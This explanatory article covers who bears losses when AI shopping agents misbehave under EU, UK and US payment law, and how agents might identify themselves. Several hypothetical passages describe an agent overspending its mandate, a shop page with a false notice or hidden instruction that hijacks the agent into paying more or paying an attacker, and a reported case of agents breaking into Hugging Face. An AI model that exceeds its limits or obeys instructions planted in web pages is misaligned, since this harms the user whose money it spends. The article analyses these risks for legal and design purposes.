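Under Article 64 of PSD2, the EU directive behind the current payment rules, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. She can consent to a single payment or to a series, and if she withdraws her consent to a series, any later payment in it is unauthorised. A mandate for an agent looks a lot like consent to a series, provided her bank has agreed to accept consent in that form.

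If Ines denies authorising a payment, Article 72 puts the burden of proof on the bank. A log showing that somebody used her card or phone correctly isn't necessarily enough to prove that she agreed, or that she was careless.

The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The only exception in the EBA's *Article 73* is for a bank that has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them in writing to the national authority.

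If somebody has stolen or misused Ines's card or credentials, Article 74 lets the bank make her bear up to 50 euros of the loss (35 pounds in the UK). She pays nothing if she couldn't have noticed the theft before the payment, or if the bank didn't require strong authentication. But she bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent in protecting her credentials. Gross negligence means more than ordinary carelessness, and PSD2's example is keeping a PIN beside the card where anyone can read it.

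So if a thief spends 200 euros, Ines might lose nothing, 50 euros or all 200, depending on how the thief got in and how the bank checked the payment.

The Court of Justice's *Payment services* (2026) summarises a recent Polish case in which a woman selling something online followed a link from a supposed buyer and typed her bank login into a copy of her bank's website. The thief transferred about 700 euros, and the bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. On 15 October, the Court ruled that a bank must refund the customer first. It can then try to recover the money from the customer, but it has to prove gross negligence.

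The new Payment Services Regulation will largely undo this. Under Article 56 of the Council of the European Union's April text, a bank may also hold back the refund if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence and explains them to the customer in writing. It then has 15 business days to pay or justify its refusal. Berryman notes that the chair of Parliament's economic committee said in May that she would recommend accepting the text without amendments, so Parliament seems unlikely to change this. The delay could affect many users of agents, since a bank could readily suspect gross negligence when a customer has given an outside company her banking password.

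### The US rule on shared access

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave an "access device", unless she has told her bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

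The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, interprets "access device" broadly. Its *§ 1005.2 Definitions* lists debit cards, PINs and telephone payment codes as examples, so an online banking password very probably counts. According to the official commentary, if a consumer gives her card to a relative or colleague who then exceeds the authority she gave, she is fully liable until she has notified the bank.

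If Ines were in the United States and had given the operator her password, she would probably be treated like someone who lends her brother a debit card for one purchase and finds that he has used it for another. Her bank would owe her nothing for purchases made before she called.

It's less clear how this works for an agent with its own credential. The CFPB defines an access device as a means of access that the consumer may use to start transfers. Ines can't use a token that works only with the agent's key, so the token may not be an access device. If it isn't, the exclusion wouldn't apply, but the bank could still argue that the agent's operator had actual authority, or that Ines benefited because she received the grinder.

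US law protects careless customers more than EU law does when their money is stolen. Under US law, negligence doesn't increase the customer's share of the loss, even if she wrote her PIN on the card.

| Question | EU now | EU under the new regulation | US bank accounts and debit cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove that the customer authorised the payment? | The bank | The bank | The bank |
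| When must the bank refund an unauthorised payment? | By the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud | The same, but it may take 15 business days if it suspects fraud or gross negligence | Usually within 10 business days, at least provisionally |
| What does the customer pay after a theft? | Up to 50 euros | Up to 50 euros | Up to $50 if she reports it within two business days of learning of it, usually up to $500 after that, and possibly more if she ignores her statement for 60 days |
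| What if she was grossly negligent? | She may bear the whole loss | She may bear the whole loss | Her share stays the same |
| What if somebody she gave access to goes too far? | It depends on what she consented to | It depends on what she consented to | She pays until she tells the bank |

US credit cards come under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act, which limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. It treats a use as authorised if the user had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", so the law of agency applies.

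### Chargebacks

A chargeback reverses a card payment under the card network's rules. It can help when Ines did authorise the payment but something is wrong with the purchase, and it also lets her bank recover money that it has refunded to her after a fraud. It usually works like this:

1. Ines complains to her bank.
2. The bank picks a reason from the network's list, such as fraud, goods that never arrived, or goods that don't match their description. It takes the money back from the shop's acquirer.
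3. The acquirer takes the money from the shop.
4. The shop accepts this or contests it with evidence, such as proof of delivery.
5. If the two sides still disagree, the card network decides.

If the shop has gone out of business or disappeared, the acquirer usually has to bear the loss. This gives acquirers a reason to check shops before letting them take cards.

Shops that authenticate the cardholder with 3-D Secure can normally pass losses from fraud to the bank that issued the card. An agent's order at 3 a.m. may come without that authentication, which leaves the shop exposed to those losses. Coffee Corner would presumably like a signed mandate to protect it in the same way, but a mandate does so only if the card network's rules provide for it. These rules are contracts between companies, so the networks could change them without new legislation.

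### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

Agency law covers people who act for others. Suppose Ines sends her brother to buy a grinder and tells him to spend no more than 80 euros. Her instruction gives him actual authority to spend up to 80 euros, and he exceeds it if he spends 120.

Ines may still have to pay the shop. If she has told Coffee Corner that her brother handles all her orders, he has apparent authority, meaning that her own words or conduct gave the shop good reason to believe she had authorised the purchase. She can then try to recover the extra 40 euros from him. If the shop had only her brother's word, she isn't bound, but she can become bound by keeping the grinder once she knows what happened. Lawyers call this ratification.

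Software doesn't fit this, because legal agency is a relationship between persons. A legal agent must agree to act, owes duties to the principal, and can be sued for breaking them. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a standard summary of US law by the American Law Institute, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Under this approach, a purchase by Ines's software is a purchase by Ines, much as if she had posted an order form.

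That could be worse for her than having a human agent. Agency law has rules for when her brother exceeds his authority, but a tool has no authority to exceed, so a court might treat whatever it did as her act. However, the operator is a company, which can be a legal agent. If it agreed to shop for Ines, a court could treat the software's purchases as the operator's purchases on her behalf and apply the usual limits on an agent's authority. Operators may well try to avoid this by stating in their terms that they only supply software.

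A signed mandate helps here whichever view a court takes. If Coffee Corner has received a mandate signed by Ines with a limit of 80 euros, it can't reasonably believe that she authorised 120. The shop wouldn't be told about the limit if the agent just logged in with her password.

Courts and tribunals have dealt with simpler software by looking at the people and organisations behind it. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's Court of Appeal examined what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, and held that the mistake did not make the trades void. Examining the developers'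 knowledge is harder with an AI agent, because they probably never thought about the particular transaction.

### The agent spends more than the mandate allows

Suppose the agent buys a grinder for 120 euros, 40 euros over Ines's limit. The outcome depends largely on where she set the limit.

If a customer has set a payment limit at her bank, a payment above it shouldn't go through. Under Article 51 of the Council of the European Union's text, the bank must refuse the payment order and tell her why. If the bank pays anyway, its own records show the mistake.

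If the limit is in a signed mandate, Ines also has good evidence. She can show a mandate for 80 euros next to an order for 120, and the receipts should show which firm accepted the order. In the EU and the UK, this gives her a strong argument that she never consented. Her bank would probably refund her and try to recover the money from whichever company skipped the check. It isn't settled whether the whole payment is unauthorised or only the extra 40 euros. PSD2 refers to the amount of the unauthorised transaction, which suggests all 120, but Ines could hardly expect to keep the grinder after a full refund.

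Her position is much weaker if she typed the limit into a chat with the agent and stored her card details there. The bank sees an ordinary card payment, and the evidence of her limit is on the operator's server. The bank might argue that she consented to whatever the agent bought, or that sharing her credentials was grossly negligent.

The new regulation may help Ines slightly. Under Article 49, a payment isn't authorised if a third party started or changed it without the customer's consent. The 120-euro payment seems to be unauthorised under this rule if a court regards the operator as a third party, but not if it regards the software as Ines's tool, because then there was no third party.

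In the US, Ines would probably have to pay. She gave the operator access, it went beyond her instructions, and she received a grinder. If the agent used a credit card, the bank could argue that the agent had apparent authority. Ines could still claim against the operator for breach of contract, but software companies' terms often limit such claims to the fees the customer has paid. If she pays 5 euros a month for the agent, the capped amount might not even cover the extra 40 euros.

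### It buys the wrong item within the mandate

Suppose Ines asks for a burr grinder, which crushes the beans evenly, and the agent buys a blade grinder for 80 euros. The shop is on her list and the price is within her limit, so the purchase passes every check.

The signed records show only that the buyer allowed a purchase of this kind. Unless the mandate specified a product, the best evidence of what she asked for is her conversation with the agent, which the operator holds.

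Her bank is unlikely to owe her anything in the EU, the UK or the US, because she authorised the payment. A chargeback will probably fail too, because Coffee Corner described the blade grinder accurately and delivered what the agent ordered.

In the EU and the UK, consumer law solves most of this problem without anyone having to decide who was at fault. A consumer who buys online can normally return goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The shop refunds the price and the standard delivery cost, though Ines may have to pay to send the grinder back. US federal law gives online shoppers no such general right, so an American customer depends on the shop's returns policy.

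The right to return goods excludes hotel bookings for particular dates, made-to-order goods, and many downloads once the customer has started using them. If the agent books the wrong weekend, Ines is left with a claim against the operator.

EU law requires digital services to match their contract and be fit for their usual purposes. A shopping agent that can't tell a burr grinder from a blade grinder is arguably unfit. The standard remedies are to fix the service, reduce its price or end the contract. A price reduction on a 5-euro subscription wouldn't cover the cost of a hotel room. Compensation for the room depends on national law and on what liability the operator's terms validly exclude. So the least settled question here is what standard of shopping the operator promised.

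### A malicious page misleads the agent

Coffee Corner's false recall notice made Ines's agent buy the grinder that cost 35 euros more. No signature covers the notice, so she needs a copy of the page as the agent received it to prove the trick. The shop may have changed the page since, so the operator's logs could be her only evidence.

News coverage of the new EU rules, such as Jornal Económico's *Comissão do PE aprova reembolso da banca por burlas* (2026), has concentrated on full refunds for victims of some scams. Ines wouldn't get one of these refunds. As The Portugal Brief explains, the rule covers scams in which criminals pose as the customer's own bank, while payments to people posing as a relative, courier or investment adviser still count as authorised. Coffee Corner never pretended to be her bank. The rule also requires that somebody manipulated the consumer, but the shop manipulated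 Ines's agent.

She could try another route to a refund. Under both PSD2 and the new regulation, a payer can get her money back for an authorised payment made through the shop if her authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected. She has eight weeks to ask. Ines's mandate meets the first condition. The second is difficult to meet because she set the limit at 80 euros, though she could point to her usual spending.

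The shop should bear this loss, and a court would probably try to reach that result. A false statement made to persuade someone to buy can give the buyer a claim, and EU law prohibits misleading practices towards consumers. But lawmakers wrote these rules with human readers in mind, so Coffee Corner might argue that it never misled Ines, because she didn't see the notice. If software is merely her instrument, though, deceiving it should count as deceiving her, since otherwise a shop could escape liability by lying only to machines.

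In practice, she can return the grinder within 14 days and buy the cheaper one. If a shop takes the money and sends nothing, she can ask for a chargeback because the goods never arrived, without explaining how the shop fooled her agent.

Under US law, a payment is unauthorised if a thief tricks a consumer out of her login details and uses them to make it, but generally not if she is tricked into sending the money herself. A payment by a hijacked agent falls somewhere between the two, because the attacker never obtained Ines's credentials but controlled what the agent did with them. The bank would argue that her own tool sent the money, and it might win.

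The EU has a similar gap for more serious attacks. If a hidden instruction makes Ines's agent send 80 euros to the attacker, one could argue that a third party started or changed the payment without her consent. The argument is much stronger if the attacker's shop isn't on her list. If the attacker stays within the mandate, Ines has formally agreed to pay.

### A stranger's copy uses her credential

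Finally, suppose one of the operator's contractors copies the agent and its key and spends the remaining 200 euros of Ines's allowance. The signatures won't reveal the theft, but an unfamiliar network address or a reused token might. For physical goods, the delivery address may be the most useful clue, since the contractor would presumably have them sent to an address other than Ines's.

In the EU and the UK, this is the clearest of the four cases. Ines never consented, so the payments are unauthorised and her bank has to refund them. She probably doesn't owe even the 50 euros, because she had no way of noticing a theft from the operator's server. She also owes nothing if the bank let the purchases through without strong authentication. If the shop's payment provider chose to skip that authentication, Article 60 of the new regulation requires it to cover the bank's loss.

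The new regulation also gives banks a reason to act on warning signs. A bank must suspend a payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, and a sudden run of orders to a new address might be enough. If the bank doesn't suspend the payment, the customer bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently.

The main uncertainty is whether the bank can blame Ines for trusting the operator. If she signed a mandate in a format her bank accepts, that hardly looks like gross negligence. If she gave the operator her banking password against the bank's terms, the bank has a better argument, though it still has to prove gross negligence.

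In the US, the stranger's payments are also unauthorised, and Ines would lose at most $50 if she reported them quickly. But the bank might argue that when she gave the company access, she also gave it to the company's contractor. A contractor who steals files and spends the money at home hardly seems to be acting for the operator. A dishonest employee using the operator's own servers would be a harder case.

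Once Ines tells her bank that the operator no longer has her permission, any further payments it makes are unauthorised. She doesn't have to list or count the forty copies, because under US law permission applies to the person or company she gave access to. The bank then has a good reason to block all the copies.

If Ines had rented out her credentials and then reported them stolen, the bank would have to prove that she took part.

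### Dividing the loss

Under most of these rules, the loss falls on Ines, her bank or the shop. The operator and the developer have more control over how the agent behaves, but payment law rarely makes them pay.

Leaving the loss with the user is the simplest option, and it's what major US banks have told customers to expect when an agent makes a mistake. Ines did choose the agent and its limits. But she can't inspect its code, and she has little reason to sue over 35 euros. Suppose a fault costs each of an operator's 100,000 customers 35 euros:

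100,000 × 35 = 3,500,000 euros

Suppose fixing a fault would cost the operator 50,000 euros. The operator should fix it, but if the customers bear the loss and none of them sues, it saves that money by doing nothing, at least until the customers leave.

Making banks bear the loss is more convenient because they have money and already handle complaints. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, presents Britain's rules on scams as a possible model. Under those rules, the sending payment firm must refund most consumers whom a fraudster has tricked into making a bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, up to a total of 85,000 pounds per claim.

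If the same rule applied to Coffee Corner's trick, Ines's bank would pay 17.50 euros and the shop's payment provider would pay the other 17.50. The provider would have a reason to stop serving shops that deceive agents. It would also find repeated deception easier to notice, because it would receive claims from many banks about the same shop.

The analogy has some gaps. The British scheme doesn't cover card payments or ordinary disputes with a genuine shop. Payment firms may deduct up to 100 pounds from most claims, enough to reduce a claim for 35 euros to nothing. The split also doesn't include the operator, even if its software was easy to fool. Freshfields warns that banks could face very large losses because agents can approve payments so quickly, and suggests that banks use contracts to share the risk with agent developers.

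Such contracts seem sensible where a bank has chosen the agent company as a partner. But Ines's bank may never have heard of her operator, so the two have no contract to put the clause in. A card network could instead require operators to accept liability before it lets their agents pay. Small operators might need insurance or a deposit, since a company with 20,000 euros in the bank can't cover a loss of 3.5 million.

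The new EU regulation creates some liability for technology companies. Article 58 applies to payment schemes and technical service providers, which can include companies that authenticate users or run the screens that collect payment details, as long as they never hold the money. If their failure prevents strong authentication, they must compensate the shop or the payment firms in proportion to their share of the failure, up to the amount of the payment. The article doesn't require them to compensate Ines, and it doesn't apply when an agent takes her through authentication properly and then buys the wrong grinder.

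Product liability doesn't fill the gap either. A new EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It can make a manufacturer pay for injuries, damaged property and lost data without proof of negligence. The directive could help if faulty software made the grinder catch fire, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as paying 80 euros for something worth 45. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules but withdrew them in 2025.

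Accountability is easier to establish when an organisation runs agents for itself. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. Its claim depends on who ran the agents, so it probably does not need to work out which instance did what or whose credential it used.

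### The UK asks whether the rules need changing

British payment law still closely follows the EU's PSD2, but the UK can now change it independently. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), which ran from July to October, acknowledges that the current rules predate AI agents and may not fully accommodate them. It asks in Question 15 whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating.

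The government hasn't proposed an answer, but some of its other plans would affect agents. It has committed to starting the process of revoking the detailed authentication rules, so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, can write rules that focus more on results. It also wants to give payment initiation firms a new right to lodge a mandate for a series of payments with a customer's bank. An operator with the right licence could then ask the bank to store Ines's limits. The bank, which has no stake in how the agent shops, would hold the best evidence in a dispute.

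The consultation also leaves open who should write the liability rules. The UK government may keep important consumer protections in legislation and let the FCA set more technical requirements. The FCA could probably respond faster if agents started failing in unexpected ways, while rules in legislation would give customers and banks more certainty about who pays.

Banks may have to act before either of them changes anything. The FCA's Consumer Duty already requires financial firms to try to achieve good outcomes for retail customers. Freshfields notes that the regulator has treated poor scam detection as a foreseeable harm under this duty, and may treat a bank's failure to adapt its fraud checks to agents the same way. That could make it harder for Ines's bank to argue that her choice of agent was not its concern, though it wouldn't automatically get her 35 euros back.

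## Agents outside a payment network, and agents that show no credential

Cryptography does only part of the work when Ines buys a grinder. The rest comes from arrangements between the companies involved:

- Authorities license and supervise Ines's bank and the shop's acquirer, and the acquirer has checked the shop.
- Banks and acquirers have all signed up to the card network's rules, so they know in advance who pays for what.
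- Every payment request goes to Ines's bank before any money moves, and the bank can decline it.
- The bank and the network look for fraud across millions of payments, which are easy to compare because each has an amount, a payee and a time.
- A refund or a chargeback can reverse the payment.
- Somebody usually has the money to cover a loss, and its size is rarely in doubt.

An agent doing other work may have few of these supports, however good its keys are. Suppose Ines has three more agents. One emails her landlord about a broken boiler, another fixes bugs in an open-source program she helps maintain, and the third files a claim for housing benefit.

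| Support | Email to the landlord | Change to the code | Benefits claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed members | None, since anyone can run a mail server | None, though the site that hosts the code knows the account | The agency is a public body, but the agent's operator may need no licence |
| Common rules | Mostly technical standards | The site's terms, and a software licence that usually disclaims liability | Benefits law, with penalties for false claims |
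| Somebody who can decline | The landlord's mail provider, which doesn't know Ines | Another maintainer, if the project requires a review | The agency, but it has to give a lawful decision |
| Fraud monitoring | Spam filters | Automated tests and reviewers | Comparison with tax and other records |
| Reversal | None once the landlord has read it | Easy for the code, impossible for data that has leaked | The agency can recover an overpayment, but a late payment may already have cost Ines her flat |
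| Money to recover | Rarely a clear sum | Losses may far exceed what a volunteer owns | Deductions from later benefits |

The email has the least protection. If a hijacked agent tells the landlord that Ines is moving out, an apology may not stop him promising the flat to someone else. The benefits claim looks better protected, because the agency knows who Ines is and can check her income. But a bank can decline an odd payment in a fraction of a second, while an agency has to consider each claim properly and often hear an appeal.

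That duty becomes a burden when software makes claims easy to write. Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, reports in *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing for public services, that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. The published cases of this kind involve people and firms using AI, not agents working by themselves. Better identity checks would have done little to help the municipality, since most of the objections presumably came from real homeowners with a right to object.

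### What could replace the missing supports

For actions that nobody can reverse, the simplest substitute is a delay. Suppose a hijacked agent sends r emails a minute, Ines notices after d minutes, and her mail provider holds every message from the agent for h minutes before sending it. If she can cancel everything still waiting, the number that get out is

r × max(0, d − h)

At 30 emails a minute, 600 go out if there is no delay and Ines notices after 20 minutes. A 15-minute delay reduces that to 150, and a 20-minute delay stops them all. The delay is useless if she is asleep, and it's a nuisance when an email is urgent, such as one about a leaking boiler.

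Ines's own mail provider is also the best candidate for the role of the bank, which can decline a payment. It holds her account and sees every message before it leaves, while the landlord's provider sees only the messages that reach it. Ines's provider could limit how many strangers the agent may write to in a day.

The software project can let the agent propose changes but require a person to accept them, try each change on a few users first, and keep passwords away from the agent. These safeguards prevent a good deal of harm that restoring the old version wouldn't repair. The benefits agency can let an agent prepare a claim but ask Ines to confirm it before submission. If an agent asks to send her payments to a new bank account, the agency can write to her at the address it already had and wait a week before making the change.

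The recoverable money in a payment is harder to replace. An operator could buy insurance, but the insurer would have to put a price on a lost flat or a leaked medical record. Loosemore thinks payments show that signed instructions, restricted means of payment and proper records can work together, but doesn't know whether the approach will work for benefits, health and housing.

### How an agent declares itself

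All these services could set separate rules for agents if they could recognise them. Websites have traditionally relied on a program's user-agent string and its network address. The user-agent string is a line of text that gives the program's name, but any program can send any name. The network address is harder to fake, but many unrelated customers of a cloud company may use the same block of addresses.

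Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a better method, usually called Web Bot Auth. The agent signs each web request and gives an address where the website can find the agent's public key. An IETF working group has adopted the method, but it is still a draft. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both use Web Bot Auth, with public keys that the card networks publish in their own directories.

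Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain how this works at Cloudflare, a company that many websites use to filter their traffic. Suppose Ines's agent wants to look at a grinder:

1. Its developer has already registered the agent with Visa, which lists the agent's public key in its directory.
2. The agent prepares a request for the grinder's page at Coffee Corner. It signs the details:

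   signature = Sign(agent's private key, website, page, start time, expiry time, key number, fresh number, purpose)

3. Cloudflare receives the request on the shop's behalf and makes sure that the signature and its details are present.
4. It looks up the public key by its number, fetching it from the directory if necessary.
5. It checks that the signature hasn't expired. In Lohe and Allen's example, a signature lasts an hour.
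6. It checks that nobody has used the fresh number recently.
7. It reads the purpose, which marks the agent as either browsing or paying.
8. It puts the signed details back together and verifies the signature. If everything is in order, the shop's own rules decide whether the agent may see the page.

Web Bot Auth alone proves little about an agent's operator. According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature shows that somebody with a key published at a given address signed the request, but not who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. The main benefit is that Coffee Corner can recognise a party it dealt with last week. An operator with a bad record can move to a new address, because the method is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

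Registration with Visa adds some protection, since a banned operator would have to get Visa's approval again. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* describes how shops check signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents. So Coffee Corner learns that Visa has approved the agent, and Visa presumably knows which company registered it.

The signature proves even less about Ines. Web Bot Auth doesn't authenticate human users or define how they delegate to agents. Lohe and Allen write that their sample request shows authority to browse for a specific Visa cardholder, but none of its fields names a cardholder. Visa's protocol handles this with separate data, which the shop can use to check whether the customer already has an account there. Like a standard DPoP proof, the sample signature also leaves out the contents of an order.

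Visa's *From bot to buyer* points out that agent purchases often look like the patterns that older fraud systems block, so an agent that registers and is approved should have fewer orders refused. But this helps only where a card network keeps the list, and the agent that writes to Ines's landlord has no Visa directory to join. Birch objects that, even for shopping, registration with a card network doesn't provide portable, legally recognised proof of who an agent's principal is.

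### Agents that show nothing

An agent can also work inside the customer's own browser. If Ines has already logged in to Coffee Corner, the agent clicks the same buttons she would. The shop receives her usual cookies (the small files that keep her logged in) from her usual device, so it may have no sign that software is doing the clicking.

Open models make this harder to prevent. Ines could download one and run it on her laptop, with no operator for Visa to approve or a regulator to fine. If the software signed its requests, she could remove that feature. A law that required AI companies to label their agents' traffic would therefore miss some agents, probably including those whose users have the most to hide.

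Shops can try to detect agents from how they type and click, but mistakes add up quickly. Suppose 200 of 10,000 orders come from undeclared agents, and a detector catches 90% of the agents but also flags 2% of the people:

agents flagged: 0.90 × 200 = 180

people flagged: 0.02 × 9,800 = 196

More than half of the flagged orders come from people.

### Amazon against Perplexity

The best-known dispute about undeclared agents concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Its optional assistant can shop on Amazon while the customer is logged in. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for somebody and for refusing to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The blog Educated Guesswork notes a further complaint, that Comet presents itself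 as Google's browser, Chrome. This can be innocent. Agents built on Chrome's underlying software may use its name so that pages display properly, according to Meunier and Major.

A district court ordered Perplexity to stay out of customers' Amazon accounts in March 2026, but the appeals court soon paused the order and then cancelled it on 4 August. The decision depended on who "accesses" a computer under US hacking law. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains how the assistant works:

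1. The customer asks it to find a product.
2. It takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on where to go next.
4. The browser, still on the customer's computer, requests the page from Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges treated the assistant as a tool and concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon, with its help. They also thought Amazon had offered only weak evidence of harm, such as the possibility that the assistant would not choose the best price.

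The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that it covers only the federal hacking law and its Californian counterpart, and that the judges were assessing Amazon's chances of winning, not deciding the whole case. The result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose operator's servers contact the website directly. Ines's shopping agent runs on a server, so under US law its operator could be the one accessing the shop. If she ran the same software on her laptop and gave it the same instruction, she would more likely be the one accessing it.

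Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case has gone back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). That could matter a good deal, since the ruling depended on how those servers behaved.

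Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent, Muse, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. It compares Muse to a food delivery app, which it says should respect a restaurant's wish not to take part. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

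Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, so if Ines may shop at Amazon, software she directs may too. According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, Perplexity also warned that the first ruling would have let any platform block outside agents, whatever its users wanted. Amazon has commercial reasons to block them. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, and agents can skip the adverts. It also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, as Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* notes.

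Amazon's request for disclosure seems reasonable in itself, because a shop that knows software is ordering can ask for confirmation or set lower limits. But an agent that identifies itself is also easy to block, so agents have a good reason not to disclose what they are unless shops promise to admit those that do. Signed web requests include no such promise.

### Four ways to hold somebody responsible

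*AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the EU should build a dedicated public identity system for agents. CEPS observes that EU laws on identity, platforms and AI all assume human participants, and argues that rules about agents will be unreliable if nobody can tell which agent did what. A public system could cover emails and benefits claims, which card networks have no reason to handle.

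CEPS doesn't say who would issue these identities or what would happen to agents without one. An agent's identity helps Ines's landlord only if it can be traced to a person or company. Birch thinks the identity infrastructure Europe has already prepared for people and companies could solve the problem. Reusing it would mean less to build, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that the EU wallet was designed for citizens and that no single standard covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement.

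*Identifiers for organisations.* A company could extend its existing credentials to its agents, as GLEIF proposes. This would work well for a software company whose agent changes a customer's code, because the customer would know whom to sue. It wouldn't cover Ines when she volunteers on a free program.

Loosemore wants services to check an agent's evidence when there is any, and also to put limits on important actions, whoever performs them. These limits include spending caps, a fresh confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the action. One of Loosemore's diagrams has the rule "No signature, no entry", which can work only where agents and people use separate interfaces. An agent in Ines's browser uses the interface for people, where only the limits protect her. The limits also protect her from thieves, but honest people have to go through the extra confirmations too.

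*Proof that a person stands behind the account.* Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, propose a credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, perhaps a government, checks people and gives each of them at most one. In simplified form, the holder's software then calculates a different pseudonym for every service:

pseudonym = F(holder's secret, name of the service)

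A discussion forum would always see Ines under the same pseudonym, so she couldn't open a thousand accounts there, and a ban would last. Another forum would see an unrelated pseudonym, so the two forums couldn't link their records of her by comparing pseudonyms. She could also use the credential to vouch for her agent.

This suits the forum, which mainly wants to limit how much each person can post. It doesn't suit the benefits agency, which has to know whom to pay, or a landlord who wants compensation. People could also rent out their credentials, as some already do with bank accounts, and anonymity would make them harder to find. But a spammer who needs a thousand accounts would still have to recruit a thousand people.

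### The price of making everyone identify their agents

Governments could require every agent to carry proof of who sent it. The most common objection is that companies could then track people. If Ines's agent gave her name to each of twenty shops while comparing grinders, all twenty would learn what she wanted, though she bought from only one. SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?* warns of this, and of the alternative in which one platform holds the records of everything people do through their agents.

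SpruceID, which sells identity systems to governments, suggests that independent intermediaries hold the records linking agents to people. Coffee Corner would see a pseudonym, and the intermediary would name Ines only if the law required it, much as a bank handles customer records. The agent would also disclose only what each service needs. A wine shop might learn that the buyer is over 18 and has permission to spend 80 euros, but not her date of birth.

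These measures would prevent a lot of casual tracking. But the intermediary's records would still attract thieves and governments, and Ines's protection would depend on how easily officials could get an order to open them. Legal process is also slow and expensive. It might be worthwhile after a serious crime, but a shop wouldn't go to court to find out who owed it 80 euros. For ordinary losses, the shop would need the intermediary to pay it first and then recover the money from Ines.

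The World Bank has estimated that around 850 million people have no official proof of identity. They couldn't get a credential that depends on a passport, so being able to disclose less of it wouldn't help them. SpruceID reports that more than 840 million people are now eligible for digital credentials in wallets, up from about 65 million in 2021. That is about a tenth of the world's population, and some of those eligible may not have a suitable phone.

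The people who would benefit most from an agent that fills in forms may be among those left out. A benefits agency could accept a social worker's confirmation or an in-person appointment instead of a passport, and keep its ordinary routes open for people without an agent. The agency would have to pay for this, and fraudsters would also try the routes with weaker checks.

The last objection is that large companies could decide whose agents can operate. According to Birch, Mastercard holds that only registered agents can transact on its network. A small operator that fails to get approval might lose most of its customers, even if its agent is safe. Web Bot Auth is more open because any operator can publish a key without asking permission or arranging anything with the website first.

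Credentials from several independent issuers would also make it harder for one company to exclude an operator, but they wouldn't oblige a shop to accept the operator's agent. Amazon, for example, could still turn Muse away even if Muse proved exactly who sent it.
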